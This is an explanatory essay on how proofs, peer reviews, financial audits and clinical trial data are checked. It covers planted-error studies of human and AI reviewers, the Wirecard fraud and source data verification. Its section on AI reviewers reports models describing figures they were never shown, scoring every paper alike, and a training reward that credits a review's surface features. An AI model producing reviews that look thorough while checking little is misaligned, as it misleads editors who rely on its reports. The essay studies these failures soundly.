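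The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Compiling a proof can't reveal this kind of problem. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The announced result was therefore right, but the first theorem alone wasn't enough evidence to accept it.

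The review took time, and the committee's decision to withhold the material until it finished was controversial. On 25 November it released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about. This lets other experts start work without mistaking a compiled proof for a reviewed result. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay before publication would be useful, but wants physicists to agree on the policy openly.

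### Claims about the argument itself

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean can't check credit, and it doesn't check whether a formal proof follows the paper's argument. It treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the proposition in Euclid's *Elements* that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to match the other, and derives a contradiction. A short Lean proof can instead compare the triangle with its mirror image. It proves the same theorem but provides no evidence about Euclid's reasoning.

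Mao and colleagues had AI agents match each sentence of Euclid's proofs to a formal step, in the original order, while experts checked the matches. In the first three books they found at least 52 gaps, including two places where the translated text cites the wrong proposition. A Lean proof by a different route would not have revealed them. Once Lean has proved the right statement, a mathematician can use the theorem despite such gaps, but a referee must still consider them when deciding whether the published argument works.

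## Peer review tested with planted errors

Mathematics referees can now leave part of the checking to Lean, a program that verifies proofs. In medicine or psychology, a few people read the manuscript and advise an editor. When a journal accepts a paper, readers often assume that experts found its methods sound and its conclusions supported by its results. Many also assume that the findings are true, but reviewers can seldom confirm this because they usually see neither the experiment nor the raw data.

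Publishing also depends on authors checking their own work before anyone else looks at it, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Their AI agents produced more drafts and proofs in a few weeks than the two of them could review in months. If an author submits work like that unread, the reviewers are the first people to check it.

Editors can't easily learn how often reviewers approve bad papers, because nobody has a list of the errors in an ordinary submission. Some journals have therefore planted known errors in papers to see how many the reviewers find.

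### Flawed trials sent to medical reviewers

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal an invented report of a drug trial, with 10 major and 13 minor errors planted in it. The 203 people who reviewed it found about a third of the major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The table covers the 199 who made a recommendation.

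| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

All three groups of reviewers found a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones, the opposite of what we would expect if trivial faults had crowded out serious ones.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) got a similar result the same year at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They sent its reviewers a paper with eight weaknesses, and on average the reviewers commented on two. The researchers also tested whether hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports would help, but neither noticeably changed the number of weaknesses found.

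Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, looked more closely at the kinds of error. The study used 607 BMJ reviewers and three reports of randomised trials, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they caught most often in all three was biased randomisation. Chance has to decide who gets which treatment in a randomised trial, or the groups may differ from the start. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

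Biased randomisation is a serious flaw, but it is also a standard item in courses on appraising trials, and a reviewer can look for it in the methods section without thinking much about the subject. Judging whether the conclusions follow, or whether the study makes sense given what is already known, requires more thought about the particular paper. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, makes a similar distinction between errors in a study and errors in the beliefs behind it. His small preliminary assessment suggests that the journal's reviewers dealt well with the first kind and much less well with the second.

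Some reviewers may therefore have checked whether the trial had a recognised flaw instead of whether its conclusions followed. The counts don't prove this, because errors of context may be harder to see and none of these experiments recorded what reviewers were trying to check.

### Errors that reviewers saw but did not list

A reviewer may also notice more than she writes down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors. She recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that she told the editors the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She was sure that many others had done the same, and thought the experiment treated a scholarly judgment as an exercise in spotting errors. Richard Smith, who edited the journal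 at the time, replied that she had no evidence about the others and that some of the planted errors did concern interpretation.

Greenhalgh's objection is good, because her recommendation was right and a longer list would not have changed it. The BMJ researchers acknowledged that reviewers in their own trial might also have stopped after finding a fatal flaw. But early stopping can't explain why the reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did, since they had found no fatal flaw to stop at. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified the biased randomisation, compared with under 40 percent of the rest. The 15 reviewers who would have accepted the invented drug trial found, on average, fewer than two of its ten major errors.

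Journals normally use more than one reviewer. The average chance of finding a major error was 29 percent for the first BMJ paper. If reviewers found errors independently at that rate, two would together find about 49 percent and three about 64 percent. The real figures would be lower, because reviewers tended to find the same error.

### A day of training

In the BMJ trial of training, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly divided reviewers into three groups and asked all of them to review the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a package of exercises to do at home, and the third received no training.

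| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Trained reviewers caught about one more of the nine major errors in the second paper than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper, about six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92 percent of the home-study group and 84 percent of the workshop group did so, compared with 76 percent of the untrained group. Rejection was right for a paper with nine major errors, but the trial included no sound papers, so we can't tell from it whether trained reviewers had become better at telling good papers from bad or only harsher.

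Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and the journal didn't pay them. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed, so the later averages probably overstate how well reviewers as a whole would have done. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines this trial with three others, for a total of 616 reviewers, and finds no effect of training, feedback or mentoring on the quality of reports, though the uncertainty is wide and the trials' results differed considerably. It also reports that BMJ reviewers spent an average of just under two hours on a manuscript, with or without training.

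### References that exist and references that support the sentence

Anyone can confirm in a minute that a cited paper exists. But the reader relies on the paper supporting the sentence that cites it, and someone has to read the paper to confirm that.

Language models made the quick check newly important because they sometimes invent references. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They appeared in about 50 papers, roughly 1 percent of the accepted papers it scanned. Reviewers had read all of these papers. The NeurIPS organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. ICLR, another large conference in the field, had already made authors responsible for anything a language model wrote for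 them in 2026 submissions, and it could reject a paper outright for serious violations.

Rejecting papers with invented references is reasonable, because an invented reference is strong evidence that no author looked at the source, and it raises doubts about what else the authors didn't look at. But inaccurate statements about real sources seem to be much more common. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found that about 17 percent of statements about cited work did not match the source, and that about 8 percent were seriously wrong. Most of these errors have nothing to do with AI.

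In a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations, 10 are invented and 80 are real but seriously misdescribed. A perfect check that each cited paper exists removes the 10, but 80 of the remaining 990 are still wrong, so the share of bad citations falls only from 9.0 to 8.1 percent. A writer who knows about the check can also pass it by citing a real paper on roughly the right subject.

Software can also check whether a source supports a claim, if it reads the source. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, including citations that misquoted a number, credited a paper with the wrong method, or reversed its conclusion. Their own reviewing system, Skepthical, always retrieves and reads the cited papers. It caught 46.7 percent of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught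 more than 26.7 percent.

In machine learning the advantage disappeared. The best systems without compulsory retrieval caught 58 to 60 percent and Skepthical caught 53.3 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models have already learned more of the machine learning literature, so they need to look up less of it. A journal has more reason to require retrieval if models have learned less of its field's literature. Even with access to the sources, Skepthical missed about half of the false citations in both fields.

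### What AI reviewers catch

Several companies now sell AI reviews, and researchers have begun to test them with the method journals used on human reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. A language model then judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors. A system therefore got no credit for general criticism of a paper, whereas the judges in *FindTheFlaws* could get credit for rejecting a solution without identifying its error.

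| System | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no extra reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |

All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining systems that miss different errors. Adding more BMJ reviewers helped less because they tended to find the same flaw.

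The seven errors that nobody caught were all deletions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A reviewer can't catch a deletion by spotting a contradiction, as they might with a false sentence, so they have to know what the paper should include.

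Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when only about seven of a system's 51 comments per paper match planted errors. The rest may point to real faults in the original papers or be mistakes by the model. The 11 systems and settings in his full ranking made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper. Many are surely duplicates, but an editor who wanted to catch 93 errors would have to sort through them all.

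Zubeldia and colleagues did count false alarms, by also having the systems review clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of complaints were false. That figure depends partly on Skepthical, whose mathematics module decided which mathematical complaints, including its own, were justified. The table gives the share of planted errors that several systems caught in the astrophysics papers.

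| System and instructions | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
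| Skepthical | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

The one-sentence instruction was to write a referee report as a journal referee would. Gemini caught three times as many errors with 978 lines of instructions on what to verify, while GPT-5.5 caught about the same number either way. Claude Code, which can write and run programs, did best on numerical errors because it recalculated the numbers. In machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81.1 percent of all errors. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones probably catch more.

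Weaker models show more clearly how a review can look complete when little has been checked. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models on submissions to ICLR 2026. He planted 145 errors and verified that each was detectable from the manuscript. The models caught 12.1 percent. One of them caught about 70 percent of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant with a p-value of 0.08. Neither caught any reversed trends, where the text described accuracy as falling but the tables showed it rising. A reviewer can spot the statistical error within one sentence but has to check the table to find a reversed trend.

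Instructing the models to cross-check the numbers and figures raised their detection rate to 22.2 percent. They could therefore do some checking that they had not done unprompted, though they still missed most of the errors.

Alharbi's review form also had a space for comments on figures, with instructions to write "not assessable" if there were none. In half of the reviews based on text alone, the model described figures anyway. Without figures, both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 to every group of papers, whether people had clearly accepted them (average 6.8) or clearly rejected them (3.4). A third step, in which a model acted as editor, agreed with the conference's decisions exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper scoring at least 6, which would accept nearly every paper given scores like these.

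Making a reviewer show its evidence solves only part of this problem, because a review can support nearly all its points and still miss most of a paper's errors. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to keep a log of claims and open questions as it reads, and to cite log entries for every point in its review. Human auditors found that the cited entries supported 98.3 percent of the points, and that 87.2 percent of the entries were faithful to the manuscript. Yet the system found only 27 percent of the logical errors planted in a separate set of papers. The best competing system found 21 percent.

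The training reward may be part of the reason. It gave credit for including a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and a score; for technical depth; for pointing to specific passages; and for matching the score people had given. Most of these criteria concern whether the review contains a given feature, and none directly rewarded the model for finding an error that mattered.

### What can be planted

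An experimenter can score reviews only if each planted error has a definite location and an agreed answer. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers "objective, localisable issues" and leaves out significance, novelty and the overall quality of a review. An editor who buys the system with the highest score probably wants to know something broader, such as whether it can tell which papers deserve to be published. An editor who judges this by the detection rate is substituting a checkable attribute of the reviewer for the broader question, as the reviewers under test do with papers.

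The totals also give every error the same weight, so a typo, which is classed as a subtle error in the general category, counts as much as an abstract that contradicts the paper. Results by severity are more useful, but Zubeldia and colleagues warn that severity levels aren't comparable between types of error.

How common each kind of error is in real papers matters just as much. Suppose a system catches 90 percent of errors that lie in one passage and 10 percent of flaws in a study's design. It scores 74 percent on a benchmark where 80 percent of the errors are of the first kind, but catches only 34 percent of the serious flaws in real submissions if 70 percent of those are design flaws. Litvak sampled his errors evenly across categories and names this as his most important limitation, since the errors that AI systems miss may also be the common or important ones. He suggests estimating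 the real mix from the errors that systems find in untouched papers and correcting for the types they tend to miss. If a system catches 10 percent of a certain type, there are probably ten times as many as it reports. The correction fails for errors that no system catches, which in his test were the omissions.

The absolute scores also depend on who wrote the errors. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, so he revised it until they no longer did. A score of 71 therefore partly reflects how hard he chose to make the test. He also checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

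Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, reduced one of these problems by choosing errors for their consequences. They took papers accepted at a machine learning conference, identified the key claims, and had a language model rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. GPT-5, the best model at the time, included the right passage in 39.1 percent of 713 cases when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper, and in 19.2 percent when it could name three. This kind of benchmark is closer to measuring what an editor needs to know, but it covers only errors that can be planted by rewriting a passage, so it can't test whether a reviewer would notice that a study asked the wrong question from the start.

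Planted errors are still useful despite these limits. A reviewer that misses a reversed conclusion in the abstract has failed at something every editor expects of a reviewer. The same test can also compare two versions of a system or show that a system is bad at noticing deletions. A high score is less informative than a low one, because a reviewer who catches every wrong number may still have no idea whether the study was worth doing.

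### Choosing which research is worth doing

Planted errors can't test that last judgment, so researchers compare a model's choices with those of experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

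The best model's 60 percent is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone who guessed on every pair would get 55 or more right about 4 percent of the time, and if ten models all guessed, the best of them would do that well nearly one time in three. The result is only weak evidence that the best model could choose better than chance. Humans got 77 percent right, or about 71 pairs, which is far more than guessing would be likely to produce.

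In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reported a November rerun in which newer models did no better. Two scored near 50 percent and one scored below it. A score below 50 percent need not mean that a model prefers bad research, because with 92 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation only for scores under about 40 percent. But models of this generation prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and if judging proposals were the same kind of task, some of that ability would probably carry over. A plausible reason it doesn't is that a proof can be marked right or wrong thousands of times a day during training, while the value of a research project may take years to become clear.

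The experts' labels have the same weakness. They record which proposal experts preferred, but nobody yet knows which would have been more useful. A model would lose marks wherever it chose better than the experts. Human judges also disagreed with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so a model that reached 77 percent would have agreed with the experts about as often as their colleagues did. To find out whether experts prefer the more useful proposals, someone would have to fund both proposals in some of the pairs and compare the results.

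## Financial audits that verify management's figures

Unlike peer reviewers, who rarely see the data behind a paper, financial auditors can ask a company for its contracts, invoices and bank records, and the company pays for the time they spend reading them. Auditors give an opinion that the accounts fairly present the company's financial condition, meaning they contain no *material misstatement*, an error large enough to mislead investors. They offer reasonable assurance of this, not a guarantee, and they don't assert that the company is well run.

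This is also the claim clients say they care about. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked audit committee members, who oversee a company's auditor on behalf of its board, to choose between hypothetical auditors. The members valued accuracy most, ahead of experience, quality controls and the firm's record with inspectors.

### Checking the parts of an estimate

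An auditor can compare some figures with something outside the company, such as a bank's records. Management has to estimate amounts that nobody can observe directly, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit, future losses on loans or the value of an asset with no market price. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, warns in its *Audit Focus* that estimates generally involve subjective assumptions, which leave room for management's bias.

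Suppose a company owns a business that it expects to produce €10 million in cash next year. A common formula gives

value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate),

where the discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. With a discount rate of 8 percent and growth of 3 percent, the business is worth €200 million. The auditor confirms that the €10 million matches the budget and that the division is right. A valuation specialist says that discount rates of 8 to 9 percent and growth of 2 to 3 percent are reasonable. Every part passes, but management has chosen the favourable end of both ranges. At the other end, the value would be €143 million. A colleague who is auditing sales may also know that the business is about to lose its largest customer.

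Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about estimates like this. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to audit the details of management's estimate. They described verifying its elements one at a time and seldom described analyzing the whole critically. They also reported problems consistent with this approach. Auditors failed to notice that an estimate conflicted with other company data or with conditions outside the company, and they relied too heavily on specialists to challenge the critical assumptions. We can't learn from 24 interviews how often auditors approve a bad estimate, but the people interviewed had little reason to exaggerate their own profession's faults.

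Griffith and colleagues think the auditors were trying in good faith to be sceptical. They blame professional standards and firm policies that emphasise verifying management's model, and the way firms divide knowledge between auditors and specialists. Firms had taken procedures that work for accounts with little uncertainty and extended them to estimates. Regulators' inspection methods reinforced this practice, and firms were reluctant to change without a clearly better method.

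Auditors can reply that the rules allow this. The PCAOB's standard on estimates, *AS 2501*, permits three approaches, alone or in combination: testing the company's process, developing an independent estimate, and examining events after the date of the accounts. Testing the process is often sensible, because managers know the business better than the auditor and an independent estimate needs assumptions too. But this defence holds only if the auditor also questions management's assumptions. According to SEC documents, a 2019 revision of the standard put more emphasis on such questioning, so practice may have improved since the interviews.

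A companion experiment suggests that a lack of skill was not the main obstacle. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, prompted auditors to think differently about the evidence. Those auditors made better use of contradictory information from other parts of the audit and got better at identifying unreasonable estimates. Further analysis indicated that they had changed how they thought rather than simply working harder.

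### Wirecard's missing cash

A bank balance requires no estimating, so it should be among the easiest figures to audit. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. It had claimed that partner firms in Asia processed card payments for it and that the proceeds sat in escrow accounts managed by a trustee. The audit firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for almost a decade.

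EY's main evidence for the escrow money was letters from the trustee. Wirecard's supervisory board hired a rival firm, KPMG, to investigate, and it found letters covering about €1 billion of payments from 2016 to 2018, but no bank statements or bank confirmations. (The total reached €1.9 billion only in the 2019 accounts, which EY refused to approve.) KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) notes that the balances in Wirecard's books agreed with the letters. They were bound to match, because Wirecard's accountants had set each balance to the figure the trustee confirmed.

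In March 2016 Citadelle, the Singapore firm that was supposed to be holding about €150 million for Wirecard, told EY in writing that it had held no Wirecard money at the end of 2015. The Irish Times (2023) reports that when EY asked for an explanation, Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the letter referred only to "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day. The confirmation should not have cancelled the earlier denial, because a trustee who really holds €150 million is very unlikely to write that he holds nothing, whereas one who is helping to deceive an auditor will readily confirm any balance. A former Wirecard executive has since testified that in later years he forged bank statements and confirmations, which Citadelle passed on to EY, so documents that appeared to come from an independent party had come from Wirecard.

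In late 2019 a new trustee took over, and the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG then received more evidence, but none of it showed whether the money or the business existed.

| Evidence | How KPMG obtained it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Account statements | Electronic copies | Whether they were genuine, and whose money it was, since they did not mention Wirecard |
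| Bank letters naming Wirecard companies as owners | Scans supplied by EY | Whether the responsible department at each bank had written them |
| Assurance that one bank held the money for Wirecard | Orally, from a branch employee | Whether the employee's statement was true |
| Over 200 million transaction records for December 2019 | From a Wirecard platform | Whether the payments had happened |

KPMG checked the details closely. It noticed that two balances were each €1,000 lower in one bank's letters than in the statements, and was given an explanation involving the trustee's opening deposits. It also found that the transaction records matched the partners' statements to within 0.017 percent. But in September 2026 the presiding judge in the Munich criminal trial said the court had found no indications that the business with these partners existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.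 Wirecard's former chief executive maintains that the business was real and that others stole the profits, a theory the judges called speculation.

KPMG rightly did not treat this agreement as proof. It called bank records "absolutely necessary" and wrote that it could not say whether the revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed.

### Asking the banks

EY exposed the fraud when it stopped relying on the trustee. In Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*, EY partner Christian Orth says the firm asked Wirecard to transfer €440 million in four instalments to prove that the accounts were real, but Wirecard kept delaying. Senior managers at the banks then admitted that the certifications were "spurious". Philstar (2020) reported that Wirecard announced the banks could not match the account numbers to any account, and that both banks denied Wirecard was a client. The Philippine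 central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system.

A direct answer from the Singapore bank would probably have exposed the fraud years earlier, since Singapore police say Citadelle held no such balances between 2015 and 2017. EY has said that bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. Orth told the German parliament that EY went years without asking for bank statements and that the auditing rules allowed it to rely on trustees. Secrecy may explain why EY didn't write to the bank, but a trustee's letter is still weaker evidence than a bank's. EY could also have asked for a test transfer in any year. A dishonest company might pass that test by borrowing the money for a few days, but borrowing hundreds of millions is much harder than forging a letter.

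Martin Wambach, a special investigator for the German parliament, led a team that searched 90 gigabytes of EY's data. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, he found that EY had missed signs of fraud risk in the 2014 to 2016 audits and relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. In the 2018 audit, EY appeared to have validated the partners' revenue "only indirectly", through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. EY maintains that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith.

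In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. The regulator did not formally decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). The criminal court plans to give its verdict on Wirecard's managers on 14 January 2027. Germany's highest civil court ruled a joint test case inadmissible in October 2026, and investors' lawyers now want to resume the individual suits against EY.

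### How auditors decide how much to check

No auditor can demand this much proof for every figure. Auditors plan where to spend their effort with the *audit risk model*:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct such an error. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it, so that the auditor approves a wrong figure. The auditor sets a target for audit risk, judges the first two risks and calculates how much detection risk is acceptable. With a target of 5 percent:

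| Inherent risk | Control risk | Errors reaching the auditor | Permitted detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 / 0.10 = 50% |

In the second row, the auditor may use tests that miss half of all material errors. This is reasonable if the ratings are right, because only one figure in ten is wrong when it reaches the auditor. The target is a share of all figures, not just those the auditor approves. If every correct figure passes, 5/65 (7.7 percent) of approved figures are wrong in the first row and 5/95 (5.3 percent) in the second.

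Nobody can measure inherent or control risk directly. Auditors judge them from what they know about the company, much of which they learn from its managers, and often write "high" or "low" instead of a number. Suppose the target audit risk is 5 percent, control risk is 50 percent, and an auditor rates inherent risk at 20 percent when it is really 80 percent. The formula allows a detection risk of 50 percent, so the true audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent, four times the target. The low rating also makes the mistake harder to find, because it leads the auditor to run fewer of the tests that could reveal it.

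Fraud by senior managers makes this worse. Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if control risk is the chance that controls fail *for this kind of error*. Controls that catch half of all clerical mistakes may catch no fraud by a manager who can overrule them. Control risk is then 1, and audit risk in the example rises to 40 percent. The same managers may also prepare the documents that the auditor tests, which raises detection risk.

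A correct risk rating helps only if it changes the kind of evidence the auditor collects. After the Financial Times reported irregularities at Wirecard in early 2019, EY added staff and hours to its audit of the 2018 accounts, but still approved them. Ten more letters from the trustee would have taken longer to collect but made the fraud no easier to detect. Sponsors of clinical trials also direct their monitoring by risk. Risk-limiting election audits don't depend on a risk rating because they check randomly chosen ballots.

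### Whether audits have become rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor, made a broader criticism in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. He argued that as auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. A hospital can pass such an audit by documenting its quality procedures, even if its patients get poor care. Organisations also rearrange their work to make it easier to audit, and the public takes comfort from a certificate that mostly concerns procedures.

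The interviews about estimates support part of this, since those auditors relied heavily on management's process. But auditors can't recheck millions of transactions, and a control that works every day may prevent more errors than a yearly sample would find. So evidence that controls work is also evidence about the accounts, if somebody has tested whether those controls catch errors. The Wirecard case is also partly evidence against the idea that audits are rituals. EY's procedures reassured investors for years while the cash was missing, but EY ended the fraud within days by questioning the banks in 2020.

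### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and reports how many have a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. For the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the combined rate was 26 percent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

The deficiency rate measures how well auditors supported their opinions, as judged by inspectors. According to Griffith and colleagues, the inspectors' methods encourage piecemeal checking. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated. A clean inspection does not show that they are right, either. A firm could lower its rate by collecting better evidence or by learning what inspectors look for.

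The latest fall is also hard to explain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and that the odds of a drop this large by chance are about 1 in 14,000. A change in which audits the PCAOB selected could have contributed. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 percent, told CFO Dive that it had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and had focused on improving it.

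The blog suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, so the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The blog describes this as speculation. Inspectors still found many faults elsewhere in 2025, with rates of 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton, the next two firms (Flook, 2026). That makes a general collapse in standards unlikely, but it doesn't rule out gentler treatment of the largest firms.

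The public can't see the draft reports, but a company's audit committee can ask its auditor for the draft findings and the reasons for any changes, because the rules allow firms to share these with clients.

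## Clinical trial monitoring and its redesign around critical data

Wirecard's books matched the trustee's letters, although the money did not exist. The traditional check on clinical trials has a similar weakness. Participating hospitals and clinics, called *sites*, copy information from patients' medical records into the trial's database. The *sponsor*, the company or institution responsible for the trial, then sends monitors to compare the entries with the records. Many sponsors have applied this check, called *source data verification* (SDV), to every entry.

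Source data verification (SDV), which compares the trial database with patients' original records, detects copying errors. Doctors and regulators need to know that the patients are safe and that the main result is sound. When a monitor finds the same blood pressure in the database and the record, the nurse may still have measured it badly or made it up. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, say it was a mistake to conclude that data were correct because they had all been verified against the source. They cite estimates that SDV accounts for 25 to 40 percent of a trial's cost.

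### What full verification changes

Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, measured how much of the data SDV changes. They worked with TransCelerate, a non-profit organisation of drug companies, and used records from 1,168 completed trials. They attributed a correction to SDV if it followed a monitor's query, or if the site made it soon after a monitor had checked the same patient's visit and no other query explained it.

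| What prompted the correction | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Automatic checks in the database software | 1.4% |
| SDV | 1.1% |
| Other reviews, such as those by data managers and statisticians | 1.2% |
| No correction | 96.3% |

The researchers couldn't separate critical data from the rest. An earlier TransCelerate analysis of nine trials, which they cite, attributed only 2.4 percent of the queries in critical data to source data verification (SDV). That figure is probably too low, because monitors often write their questions on paper and the site corrects the database without a formal query.

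I-SPY COVID, a more recent trial, tested drugs for severe COVID-19 without any SDV while it was enrolling patients. Staff completed a short daily checklist for each patient, and doctors reviewed deaths and serious events centrally every week. One of the funders later insisted on SDV. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (2025) that checking the records of 333 of the 1,111 patients changed 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36 percent. No patient's outcome changed between death and recovery. The recorded day of recovery changed in nine cases, usually by about two days, and monitors found two unrecorded adverse events (harms that occur during treatment). The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 for each changed field.

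Random copying errors seldom alter the conclusion of a large randomised trial because they affect both groups alike. Suppose 30 percent of untreated patients and 20 percent of treated patients die, and copying errors reverse 1 percent of the entries in each group. The database will show 30.4 and 20.6 percent, a difference of 9.8 points instead of 10. One-sided errors are much worse. If a useless drug leaves the death rate at 20 percent in both groups, but staff who know who received it fail to record one in ten deaths among treated patients, the drug will appear to cut deaths to 18 percent. If they also leave those deaths out of the patients' records, source data verification (SDV) will reveal no mismatches.

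SDV can also miss errors in the records. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, analysed one trial's data with and without full SDV. According to the summary by Sheetz and colleagues, the corrections affected one secondary analysis but not the main conclusions. Monitors who had checked every entry still missed four ineligible patients.

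The best argument for visiting sites is that monitors can find adverse events missing from the trial data. Software can flag a missing blood test because the trial's plan, the *protocol*, requires one, but it can't detect a stroke that nobody entered. In the TransCelerate data, sites entered 7.5 percent of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8 percent within a week. For serious events, the figures were 1.7 and 3.6 percent. Sites would have entered some of these events anyway, for instance when a laboratory result came back late.

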